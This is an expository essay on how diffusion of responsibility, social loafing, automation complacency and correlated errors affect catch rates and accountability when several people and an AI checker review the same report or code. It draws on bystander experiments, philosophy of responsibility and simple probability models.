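# Diffusion of responsibility when several reviewers and an AI check the same work

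## What changes when several people and a machine check the same work

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people in a group to feel less obliged to act because others could act instead. Psychologists first studied it among witnesses to emergencies, but it also matters in any organisation where several people, and more recently an AI system, check the same work. For example, two radiologists might read the same mammogram, or two engineers and an AI tool might review the same change to a program. Managers add checkers because they expect each one to catch something the others miss, and this often happens. But people who know that others are checking sometimes look less closely, and when everyone misses an error, it can be hard to say who should have caught it.

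Here, a checker is any person or automated system that examines finished work for errors. Redundant checking means that two or more checkers look for the same errors in the same work. A checker's catch rate is the share of errors in the work that the checker finds. An escaped error is one that every checker misses.

### A report with three readers

Suppose an analyst sends a thirty-page report with sixty references to an AI checker, then to a colleague, then to a manager. The AI checker returns eleven comments, two of which point out a missing year and a misspelt name in the references. The colleague sees those two comments, assumes the tool has checked the references, and spends an hour on the argument. The manager sees the colleague's approval and reads only the summary and the recommendations. Nobody opens reference 41, a real paper that does not support the sentence citing it.

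It is hard to call any of these people careless, because each was wrong only about how much someone else's check covered. The tool had checked only the format of the references, but its comments looked just like those of a tool that had read the sources. The manager had good reason to think that a colleague who knew the subject would look at the evidence. Even the analyst may have let a doubtful citation stand because three readers were still to come.

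In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 office workers (18.9% of respondents) described senders who skip their own review of AI-written text and leave the recipient to verify the claims. One objected to colleagues who forward such text with a note asking the reader to check it. If the sender had no time to proofread, the respondent asked, "why should I take the time when I receive it?" If the sender and recipient each leave the checking to the other, nobody proofreads the text.

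Whether the report's readers checked less carefully than each would have done alone is a separate question from whether the organisation can hold anyone to account for reference 41 afterwards. The colleague might open the reference by chance and catch an error that was nobody's job to find. Or the firm might have made the colleague the error owner for references, meaning the one person who answers for that type of error being caught, and the colleague might still miss it at the end of a long day, so that accountability was clear even though the checking was poor. The difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many contributed is called the problem of many hands. Including a machine among the contributors may leave a further gap in accountability, since nobody can usefully blame it.

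### How the checkers can be arranged

In sequential checking, the checkers work one after the other, as when a second nurse recalculates a drug dose. In parallel checking, they work at the same time, as when two pilots watch an autopilot. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) also distinguishes blinded checking, in which later checkers do not see what earlier ones found, from unblinded checking, in which they do. Software review is usually unblinded, because anyone who opens a pull request (a proposed change to a program) before it is merged can read the comments already there.

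Blinding hides the other checker's findings, but Cymek points out that most people in such jobs know somebody else is doing the task too. A blinded checker can therefore still rely on a colleague, but can't do so selectively by skimming the pages the colleague left unmarked. An unblinded checker also learns over time how good the other one is. This can lead them to put in less effort or more, because people sometimes work harder when they expect a teammate to do badly, an effect called social compensation.

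An AI system can check the work at several stages. If it goes first, human reviewers spend part of their time verifying its marks, and the passages it left unmarked start to look safe. If it goes last, it cannot influence where reviewers look, but those who know it will check the work may leave it the errors they think it is good at finding. Its warnings also arrive when everyone believes the work is finished.

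A simultaneous aid shows its prompts while the person reads, as some software does with suspicious regions of a mammogram, so the person may never form an independent view of the work. With an equal vote, the person and the system read separately, their verdicts count equally, and another person settles disagreements. If both miss an error, they don't disagree about it, so nobody looks again. "We also run it through an AI" could describe any of these arrangements, and each has different risks.

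### The bystander experiments

The idea that each person feels less responsible when more people share a duty goes back to Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students sat alone in separate rooms, talked over an intercom, and heard another participant, actually a recording, have what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. Darley and Latané suggested that onlookers share both the duty to help and any blame for not helping, and that each can assume somebody else is already dealing with it.

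They started from the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours were said to have watched without acting. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues note in *Would I be Helped?* that recent work has cast doubt on that account. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a meta-analysis found that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can make people more likely to step in.

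Checking differs from an emergency in ways that affect how far the result applies. The students knew that something was wrong and had to decide whether to leave the room. Many who stayed had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right. A checker doesn't know there is an error until somebody has looked, and looking is most of the work. If responsibility diffuses here, it probably does so earlier, when checkers decide whether to look, and a checker who skips the references feels no conflict. On the other hand, a checker has been assigned the task and will have it again next week, unlike a bystander, who is there by accident.

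A similar situation to the intercom experiment occurs in offices when someone e-mails a request to several people and none of them answers. *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* proposes diffusion of responsibility as a possible explanation.

### Four causes of a weaker check

A team of checkers can miss something for reasons other than diffusion of responsibility. At least four different causes could have left reference 41 unopened, and they call for different remedies.

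Social loafing is putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. Latané, Williams and Harkins coined the term in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979). They asked male students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones, which let them make a student believe others were shouting with him when he was shouting alone. Students reached 82% of their solo intensity when they believed they had one partner, and 74% when they believed they had five. Poor coordination could not explain the drop, because the students were actually shouting alone.

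One explanation Latané and colleagues offered for loafing is that nobody could tell how much noise each person in the group made. Each member of a group of *n* then gets only 1/*n* of the reward for their extra effort. A test for loafing among checkers would have the same people check similar material alone and in a team, with the same workload. If they loaf, they should put in less effort in the team, and more again once a supervisor can see what each person contributed.

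Diffusion of responsibility weakens people's sense of obligation but may not reduce their effort. The colleague in the example read intently for an hour. Signs of diffusion include a part of the work that nobody checked, or a flaw that two people noticed and neither reported. A direct test is to tell one checker that they alone are responsible for the references, and change nothing else. If somebody now opens the references and the rest of the reading goes on as before, diffusion was the likely cause.

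Asking people whether the presence of others affects them is a poor substitute for such a test. Darley and Latané's subjects knew that others were listening and said it had made no difference to them.

Loafing and diffusion of responsibility overlap. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* cites an experiment by Alnuaimi and colleagues, with 140 people in 32 brainstorming teams, in which team size affected loafing partly through diffusion of responsibility. It may be best to think of diffusion as something that can cause loafing but can also occur without it.

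Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often or less closely than its errors warrant. It can occur even when a person works alone. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as a shift of attention from monitoring the machine to manual tasks. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it in both experts and novices when several tasks compete for attention, and found that simple practice does not remove it.

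The words "than its errors warrant" matter in that definition because it is sensible to check a tool's output less often if the tool almost never errs. Calling anybody complacent therefore requires some standard for the right amount of monitoring. Monitoring changes with the machine's record even when the number of human colleagues stays the same. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, complacency was greatest when the automation was highly and constantly reliable, but reliability made no difference when operators had only a single task.

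Reviewers can also skip checks because they have too much to do. A colleague with one hour to review thirty pages and sixty references cannot open every source, whatever they believe about the other readers. If overload is the cause, the person should skip just as many checks when working alone on material that no machine has touched, and fewer when given more time.

Checkers can perform poorly even when they work alone. In Cymek's experiments, people searched simulated mammograms for a target letter under mild time pressure. Those who worked alone in the first experiment uncovered about 89% of the image area but found only about 40% of the targets. Time pressure was probably not the only reason, because targets were scarce and searchers miss a larger share of targets when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Since these people had no partner to rely on, a 40% catch rate in a team would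 not by itself be evidence of loafing. To get a baseline in real work, an organisation can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, and count how many each checker finds.

These tests will not always separate complacency from loafing, because competing tasks are a condition for complacency and may also increase loafing. In earlier experiments where people had other tasks to do at the same time, Cymek and a co-author found a large drop in effort among second checkers who could see the first checker's results. With a single task, Cymek did not find that second checkers worked significantly less than people working alone, and suspects that workload explains the difference.

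In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people inspected circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked what it found. Both groups used the mouse to uncover almost the entire surface of the boards, and both took their time. Yet of five defects that the robot missed, people working after it found 3.3 on average, while people working alone found 4.2. This result is harder still to classify, because there was no competing task, as there is in textbook complacency, and the usual measures of effort showed no loafing. Cymek and colleagues think that people working after the robot moved the mouse just as diligently but paid less attention to what they uncovered. If so, reading times and page views are weak evidence that a second reviewer paid attention.

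### Why less effort need not mean a worse team

Even if one of these causes makes each checker look less carefully, the team may still catch more than one careful person would. Darley and Latané noticed the same about their own subjects. If each of *n* onlookers helps with probability *P*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. At the observed rates, the victim had an 85% chance of help by the end of the seizure with one onlooker, 86% with two and 84% with five. The victim's chances hardly changed, even though each person's chance of helping fell by more than half between one onlooker and five. But help came more slowly in larger groups: after 45 seconds, a lone onlooker would have helped in about half of cases, and a group of five in none.

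Outside the laboratory, having more people present can make it more likely that someone helps. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened to calm things in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of intervention by about 1.1.

Similarly, in Cymek's search task, second checkers who could see marks that supposedly came from the first checkers spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, while first checkers spent 8.9. In the last quarter of the task, when those marks stopped appearing, a first and a second checker together still found an average of 6.1 of the nine targets, while people working alone found 3.2.

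Adding a checker gains the team nothing if the resulting drop in effort is as large as the new checker's contribution. Cymek reports an earlier experiment on monitoring an automated chemical plant in which two people together cross-checked no more than one person alone.

The formula also assumes that the checkers fail independently, which was far from true in the example of the report. Its readers had correlated misses, meaning that they overlooked the same errors more often than they would have by chance. All three did some useful reading, and there was a fair chance that at least one would have noticed a contradiction between the summary and the argument. But each made almost no effort to check whether the sources supported the text, and a fourth reader who shared their assumption would have made almost none either.

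## Who answers for an error that several people could have caught

Suppose a client makes a costly decision because of the sentence that cites reference 41, and discovers afterward that the paper does not support that sentence. The client asks the firm who should have caught the error. The analyst wrote the sentence, the AI checker returned no comment on it, and the colleague and the manager both approved the report. The analyst, the colleague and the manager can each truthfully say that someone else could also have caught it.

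### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually respond to the problem by holding either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. Thompson argued that both responses distort what responsibility means. It is better to ask whether something each individual did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and whether that individual could have acted otherwise.

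In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) examined the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in a large organisation, where one employee can easily replace another. But if the excuse cleared one person, it would clear all the others, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been sufficient.

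Redundant checking makes it easier to show that each person was a cause of an error, because any one of them could have caught it. But that leaves too many causes and no obvious way to choose among them. Thompson points out that we pick out the important cause partly by what we expected of the people involved. An oil executive who neglected a duty may count as one of the main causes of a spill even if the crew on the rig contributed more to it. But nobody had asked any of the report's readers to open the references, so the client cannot single one of them out for neglecting that duty.

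The colleague can also plead ignorance because they believed the tool had checked the references properly. Thompson accepts this kind of excuse unless the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. It is harder for people in charge to use, because they can be at fault for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard the manager has a weaker excuse than the colleague, since a competent manager should expect readers to make assumptions about what others have checked.

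Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to software in a 1996 essay, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) revisits her essay for machine learning. Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for the harm it does. All four could easily arise in the example. The tool's developers and vendor add more hands, the readers may say that AI tools always miss something, the manager may tell the client that the AI passed the report, and the vendor's contract may exclude liability for missed errors.

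In a 2015 book, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined the problem of many hands more strictly. According to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they reserve the term for cases in which we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual member responsible. This differs from not knowing who did what. An investigator who lacked that information could learn some of it from a log of which sources each reader opened, but might then find that three people had each behaved reasonably.

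Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. Often several people are responsible for different parts of what happened. Perhaps the analyst is responsible for the bad citation and the manager for not assigning anyone to check the references. That may still not satisfy the client, because these are small faults and the loss may be large. Thompson makes a similar point about oil spills and financial crises, where the harm can exceed what we could reasonably blame on all the individuals combined.

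### Duty, accountability, blame and liability

The client's question is also hard to answer because "responsible" has several meanings. Van de Poel and co-authors distinguish five, and four of them matter most here. Responsibility as obligation is a duty, held beforehand, to see that something happens. Accountability is used in various ways, but here it means having to explain afterwards what happened and why. Blame applies to people who behaved badly, and liability is a duty to compensate for the loss.

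The duty to catch an error, the duty to explain it, the blame for it and the duty to compensate the client can all fall on different people. Suppose the firm had asked the colleague to check that the sources supported the text. The colleague then had the duty to open reference 41. The manager signed the report, so the manager has to explain the failure to the client. The analyst half remembered that the paper said something else but left the citation in, hoping a reader would sort it out, so the analyst probably deserves the most blame. The firm sold the report, so it refunds the fee.

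If the firm had given the colleague only one hour to check sixty references, some of the blame would shift to whoever set that limit, though the duty would still be the colleague's. Van de Poel and co-authors call their fifth meaning responsibility as virtue, which involves taking on duties voluntarily and with good judgement. A reader who opened reference 41 without being asked would be responsible in this sense.

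According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book describes a separate version of the problem of many hands for each meaning of responsibility. A team can therefore have the problem for one kind of responsibility and not for another. In the original example, it was fairly clear that the firm should compensate the client, but no one had a duty to open the references, which is also why it is hard to blame anyone for not opening them.

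### The responsibility gap

So far, this section has treated the AI checker as just one more contributor. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn raise a separate problem, because it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control. Users of an ordinary product have control because they can learn from the instructions what to expect. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such a machine does, and called this a responsibility gap.

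One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias dismisses this solution in a footnote. The system is meant for places that have no expert, and it would be unnecessary if every machine came with one.

This objection may still apply to an AI checker in an office, even though capable human readers are present. The firm may have bought the tool to save their time, and it saves none if they repeat all its checks. If they repeat only some, they rely on the tool for the rest. Matthias also notes that users can test a trained neural network but cannot look inside it to see what it has failed to learn. Similarly, a reader who sees no comment beside reference 41 can't tell whether the tool checked the source and found it satisfactory or never checked it.

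Testing could narrow this gap more than Matthias allows. Matthias says that statistics about a machine's performance don't guarantee against errors, and so don't settle who is responsible. That is true of a single error. But if the firm plants errors to test the tool and finds that it catches few unsupported citations, a manager who still relies on it for citations is careless and can be blamed for that.

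### The moral crumple zone

Someone may be blamed for an error even if nobody deserves it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how some human operators take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology's reputation instead of a driver.

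Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

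A system's formal rules can have the same effect. Elish describes how regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the plane crashes after a proper handover, only the pilot can have failed, on paper. Reviewers are in a similar position when an AI checker's terms require a human to verify every result. Under those terms, anything the tool misses is a human failure, whether or not anyone had time to verify the results.

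Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer. People are more likely to blame an operator just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated properly. Similarly, a firm that names a culprit on the day the client complains will probably name whoever approved the report last.

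These cases illustrate how misplaced blame can arise, but we can't infer from them how common it is, because Elish selected them for that purpose. Not every human who approves a machine's work is a moral crumple zone. The manager in the example had the authority and, as far as we know, the time to open reference 41. A reviewer who must approve two hundred AI-checked reports a day has very little control over what gets through, and fits Elish's description much better.

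### Does a machine checker make the problem worse?

Adding an AI checker doesn't by itself remove anyone's duties. If the colleague had a duty to open the references before the firm bought the tool, the colleague still has it afterwards, unless the firm says otherwise. The situation is different if the tool replaces a person. A human who had agreed to check the references could have been at fault for skipping them, but most philosophers think it makes no sense to blame a machine. Some disagree, and *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that it can make sense. Even if they are right, blaming the tool would not compensate the client.

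A machine also has no sense of obligation. A human checker may open one more source because missing something would be embarrassing, or because they feel obliged to the client. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, observes that autonomous machines make decisions as human adults do, but do not feel the consequences when those decisions turn out badly. The absence of these motives seems a real loss, though engineers can sometimes correct a fault in a tool more reliably than a manager can correct a habit in a person. Whether people feel less responsible when working with a machine is a question for experiments.

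Perhaps the most important practical difference is that an AI tool usually brings in another company. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises this problem for automated cars, whose developers are often loose networks of organisations with no clear hierarchy. The key people are hard to identify even in one firm, and harder when they work for several. In the example, the firm's manager can ask the colleague why nobody opened reference 41, but may have no way of asking the engineers who decided what the tool would check.

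### The case against the responsibility gap

Several philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that our practices of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace what the machine did to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, there is still no gap, because nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand that somebody take it.

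Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that the responsibility gap is hard to locate and, if it exists, fairly harmless. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer could not have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do, but is clearly to blame for being careless, as reckless or malicious people would be. So a gap could arise only when everyone took due care, and Königs thinks those who believe in gaps have not explained when a machine's autonomy would excuse people who would otherwise be to blame.

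This also answers the worry that gaps would encourage carelessness. If a gap arises only when everyone has been careful, careless people can still expect blame, claims for damages, and punishment. Königs adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage even when they are not to blame. The client could therefore be owed compensation for the loss caused by reference 41 even if an inquiry found that everyone had acted reasonably.

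One can reply to Tigard that something is still missing even if nobody deserves blame. The client has lost money, and the firm needs to know who will open the references next time. Wanting these problems addressed is reasonable even if wanting to blame someone is not. *Find the Gap* similarly shifts attention from blame for the past to making the people behind a system more answerable in future.

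Königs's argument is harder to apply to a team of checkers. The engineer in the example designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, because Königs sets the problem of many hands aside. With several checkers, each person may take what looks like due care, given what they believe about the others, and an error can still get past all of them. It is also unclear what due care requires of someone working beside a tool that rarely errs. Until the firm decides how closely the colleague should check the tool's work, it can't easily say whether the colleague was careless. Champagne objects more directly to Königs's view that we can recognise responsibility gaps without feeling any pressure to close them.

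Kiener (2025) agrees that AI poses a serious challenge for responsibility, but thinks "gap" is the wrong word because many people are responsible for the harm rather than none. This seems to describe most escaped errors better. Three people could have opened reference 41, and the tool's autonomy did not stop any of them. But the tool affected whether they could reasonably believe that the checking was already done. On this view, a machine checker mostly worsens the older problem of many hands, by adding people in other companies and giving everyone a new reason to assume that somebody has looked.

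### Who should answer

Philosophers and managers have proposed several ways to decide who answers for a shared failure. These approaches are more compatible than they seem, because they can assign different responsibilities. A firm can compensate the client while a manager explains what happened and a particular reader has the duty to check the references. Each approach causes problems when an organisation uses it for every kind of responsibility.

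One approach is to blame each person in proportion to what they did. This is fairer than picking one culprit, but it goes wrong if people treat blame as a fixed quantity to divide among the checkers. A reader who knowingly ignored a false citation is no less at fault because nine others ignored it too. Sharing the duty beforehand is even riskier. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of who puts clinical research results into practice, warns that a collective responsibility can become no one's.

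Making one person answerable for everything avoids this and gives the client somebody to call. But if the manager has to answer for sixty references, the argument and the arithmetic without time to check them, the firm has made the manager a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for errors they had little chance to catch. Thompson notes that the person at the top may also "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. The other readers, in turn, may conclude that errors are the manager's problem.

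The organisation is usually best placed to pay compensation and change its procedures. But Thompson argues that if only the organisation is answerable, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. One of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons but thinks an account that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for future decision makers.

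Thompson prefers to assign duties in advance. After a failure, an organisation should separate individual mistakes from structural faults, then appoint specific people to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame for the next failure, even if many people contributed to it. This approach adds more people but defines their responsibilities more precisely. A team of checkers could apply the same idea by making a specific person responsible for each type of error.

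Assigning a duty to a named person is not enough. Thompson says overseers must know the organisation well and be independent enough to resist pressure, but admits that these requirements can conflict, since people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* likewise holds that a person is responsible when an institution assigns the responsibility fairly. Giving a reviewer one hour to check sixty references would not be fair.

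Dividing duties too narrowly in advance creates new gaps. One reader may be responsible for the references and another for the argument, while nobody is responsible for checking whether a correctly cited claim is relevant to the conclusion. Readers who notice a problem outside their area may also decide that reporting it is somebody else's job. The more narrowly a firm defines each duty, the more it needs someone to look for errors that no duty covers.

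## The arithmetic and incentives of adding a checker

A firm can ask several checkers to look for every type of error instead of dividing up the duties, and hope that at least one of them finds each error. Whether this beats a single careful checker depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how much less each person looks because others are looking. Game theorists and economists have modeled this second effect.

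### How far catch rates can fall

Suppose one reader working alone finds 70% of the errors in a report. If a second reader is just as good and misses errors independently, together they miss 30% of 30%, or 9%, and catch 91%. A third such reader raises this to 97.3%. Cymek gives the same figures and warns that people who repeat each other's checks are rarely independent. Even if they are, the gains shrink quickly. Of every 100 errors, the second reader finds 21 that the first missed, and the third finds about six more for the same wages.

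If two readers each independently catch a share *q* of the errors, together they catch 1 − (1 − *q*)². If each reader's share falls from 70% to about 45%, the two together catch only as many errors as one did alone. Three readers match that 70% if each catches 33%, and five if each catches 21%.

These are large falls. In Latané and colleagues' shouting experiment, students who thought they were shouting with one partner reached 82% of their solo intensity. If readers' catch rates fell in the same proportion, to 57%, two readers together would still catch 82% of the errors. Loafing that much would lose about two fifths of what the second reader could have added, but the firm would still catch more errors with two readers than with one.

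A person may catch a smaller share of errors when a machine is also checking, while the machine's catch rate stays the same. Let *a* be the machine's catch rate, *p* the person's when working alone, and *y* the person's when working with the machine. If their misses are independent, both miss a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *y*) of the errors. Adding the machine lets more errors through when this share exceeds 1 − *p*, the share the person misses alone, which happens when *y* is below (*p* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). With *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.4, the threshold is 50%. At that point the machine misses 60% of the errors and the person misses half of those, so 30% escape, the same share as when the person worked alone.

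The fewer defects an AI reviewer catches, the less a person's own catch rate can drop before the AI stops being a net help. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers on 584 cases, the best systems caught about a third of the known defects. A person who used to catch 70% would have to keep catching more than 55% for such a system to help. One commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, caught only 8.1%, so a drop of three percentage points, to 67%, would cancel its contribution. Its users might not suspect this, because 78% of its comments were useful. But if the AI catches more than the person did alone, the team can't do worse than that person did, even if the person stops checking carefully.

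An average catch rate can also hide a drop in how many errors of a particular type are caught. Suppose half the errors in a report are formatting mistakes and half are unsupported citations, and a tool catches 80% of the formatting mistakes and none of the unsupported citations. Its average catch rate is 40%, but *a* is zero for citations, so if the reader checks them any less carefully, more unsupported citations will get through.

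*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found a similar imbalance in reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for AI coding agents. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments and 2.8% of the humans', while omissions accounted for 5.4% of the AI reviewers' comments and 24.6% of the humans'. Three AI reviewers together reproduced only 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that humans had raised. The scoring was strict and counted only matches with the humans' concerns, so the AI reviewers got no credit for finding problems that the humans had overlooked.

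### When checkers miss the same errors

All of these thresholds assume independent misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out what happens without that assumption, for two AI models that judge the same claims. If the two miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

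*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The first term is the share of errors that independent checkers would both miss, and the second is the share that correlation adds. For two readers who each miss 30%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint misses from 9% to 15.3%. With perfect correlation, both miss the same 30%, and the second reader adds nothing. Correlation also raises the break-even point for adding a machine. In the example with *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.4, a correlation of 0.3 means the machine does harm if the person's catch rate falls below about 62%, instead of 50%.

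Checkers can miss the same errors without communicating, because some errors are harder to see than others. Software engineers faced this problem when they ran several versions of a program side by side, hoping the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program without discussing it, then ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight failed at once. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

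AI models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them. However, this measure includes only cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens, which is what matters for an escaped error.

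Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured that directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) by asking models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, a second model from this group would correct only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 92% for an independent model of the same accuracy.

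Larger panels face the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. By a standard formula, *n* judges with correlation ρ are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which gave about 2.2 for the nine. Adding more similar models could not raise this figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

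With three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to predict how many errors they all miss. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about twice what the pairwise correlations implied. That figure rests on only 17 problems, but Chen also proves that groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often all members fail together. A firm with three checkers therefore has to count the errors that all three missed.

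Gorbett and colleagues found that buying the second model from another company, an obvious remedy, helped very little. They read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Even using a different kind of system may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models made mistakes in the same places.

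Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, about 0.07, between leading models and small open ones. But in a majority vote, a panel that mixed the two was right less often (91.5%) than the three leading models alone (93.3%). That lower accuracy matters less in a review, where one checker's objection is enough to draw attention to an error. A weak but different checker can help there, though it will also raise more false alarms.

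Human reviewers seem to add more variety than AI reviewers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared reviews of 82 scientific papers and found that the points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two humans. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human had made. Low overlap doesn't prove that reviewers are independent, since a long paper has many things to criticise and each reviewer mentions only a few.

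Medical diagnosis allows a cleaner comparison because each case has a correct answer. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues gave written cases to doctors and to five language models, including GPT-4. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, a single doctor named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. Doctors named the right diagnosis in about 51% of cases overall, so the cases the models missed were also harder for doctors, but doctors still got many of them right. The doctors didn't see the models' answers, so they could not rely on them.

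### The volunteer's dilemma

These calculations take a checker's effort as given. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, suggests why that effort might fall when others could do the same job, and connects this to Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility. In the game, everyone in a group benefits if at least one member acts, but only those who act bear the burden.

Suppose several readers could each open reference 41. A reader who opens it loses *c* in time and tedium, and every reader gains *b* if anyone opens it. A reader working alone will open it whenever *b* is greater than *c*. In a group, each reader would prefer someone else to open it, but if they all wait, they all miss out on *b*.

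*Let George Do It* explains that the game has only one equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, and in it each reader opens the reference with the same fixed probability. At that probability, a reader is indifferent between opening the reference, which yields *b* − *c* for certain, and leaving it, which yields *b* if at least one other reader opens it. The chance that none of the other *n* − 1 readers opens it must therefore be *c*/*b*, so the chance that nobody opens it is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

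The table gives the results when the cost is a tenth of the benefit. The last column shows the results with an added tool that catches the bad citation 40% of the time.

| Readers | Chance that each opens the reference | Chance that nobody does | Chance that the error escapes with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 6.4% |

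Diekmann's game doesn't include an AI tool, but one is easy to add. If the tool catches an error with probability *a*, a reader's effort matters only when the tool misses it, so the benefit of acting falls from *b* to (1 − *a*)*b* and the readers act less often. With two readers, the lost effort outweighs the tool's help unless the tool catches more than 99% of errors. If it catches 90%, opening the reference is no longer worthwhile for either reader, and the error escapes 10% of the time, ten times as often as with no tool.

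The game also has equilibria in which the same reader always opens the reference and the others never do. That reader always catches the error, and nobody gains by changing what they do. The difficulty is agreeing on who checks, which a manager can settle by naming someone.

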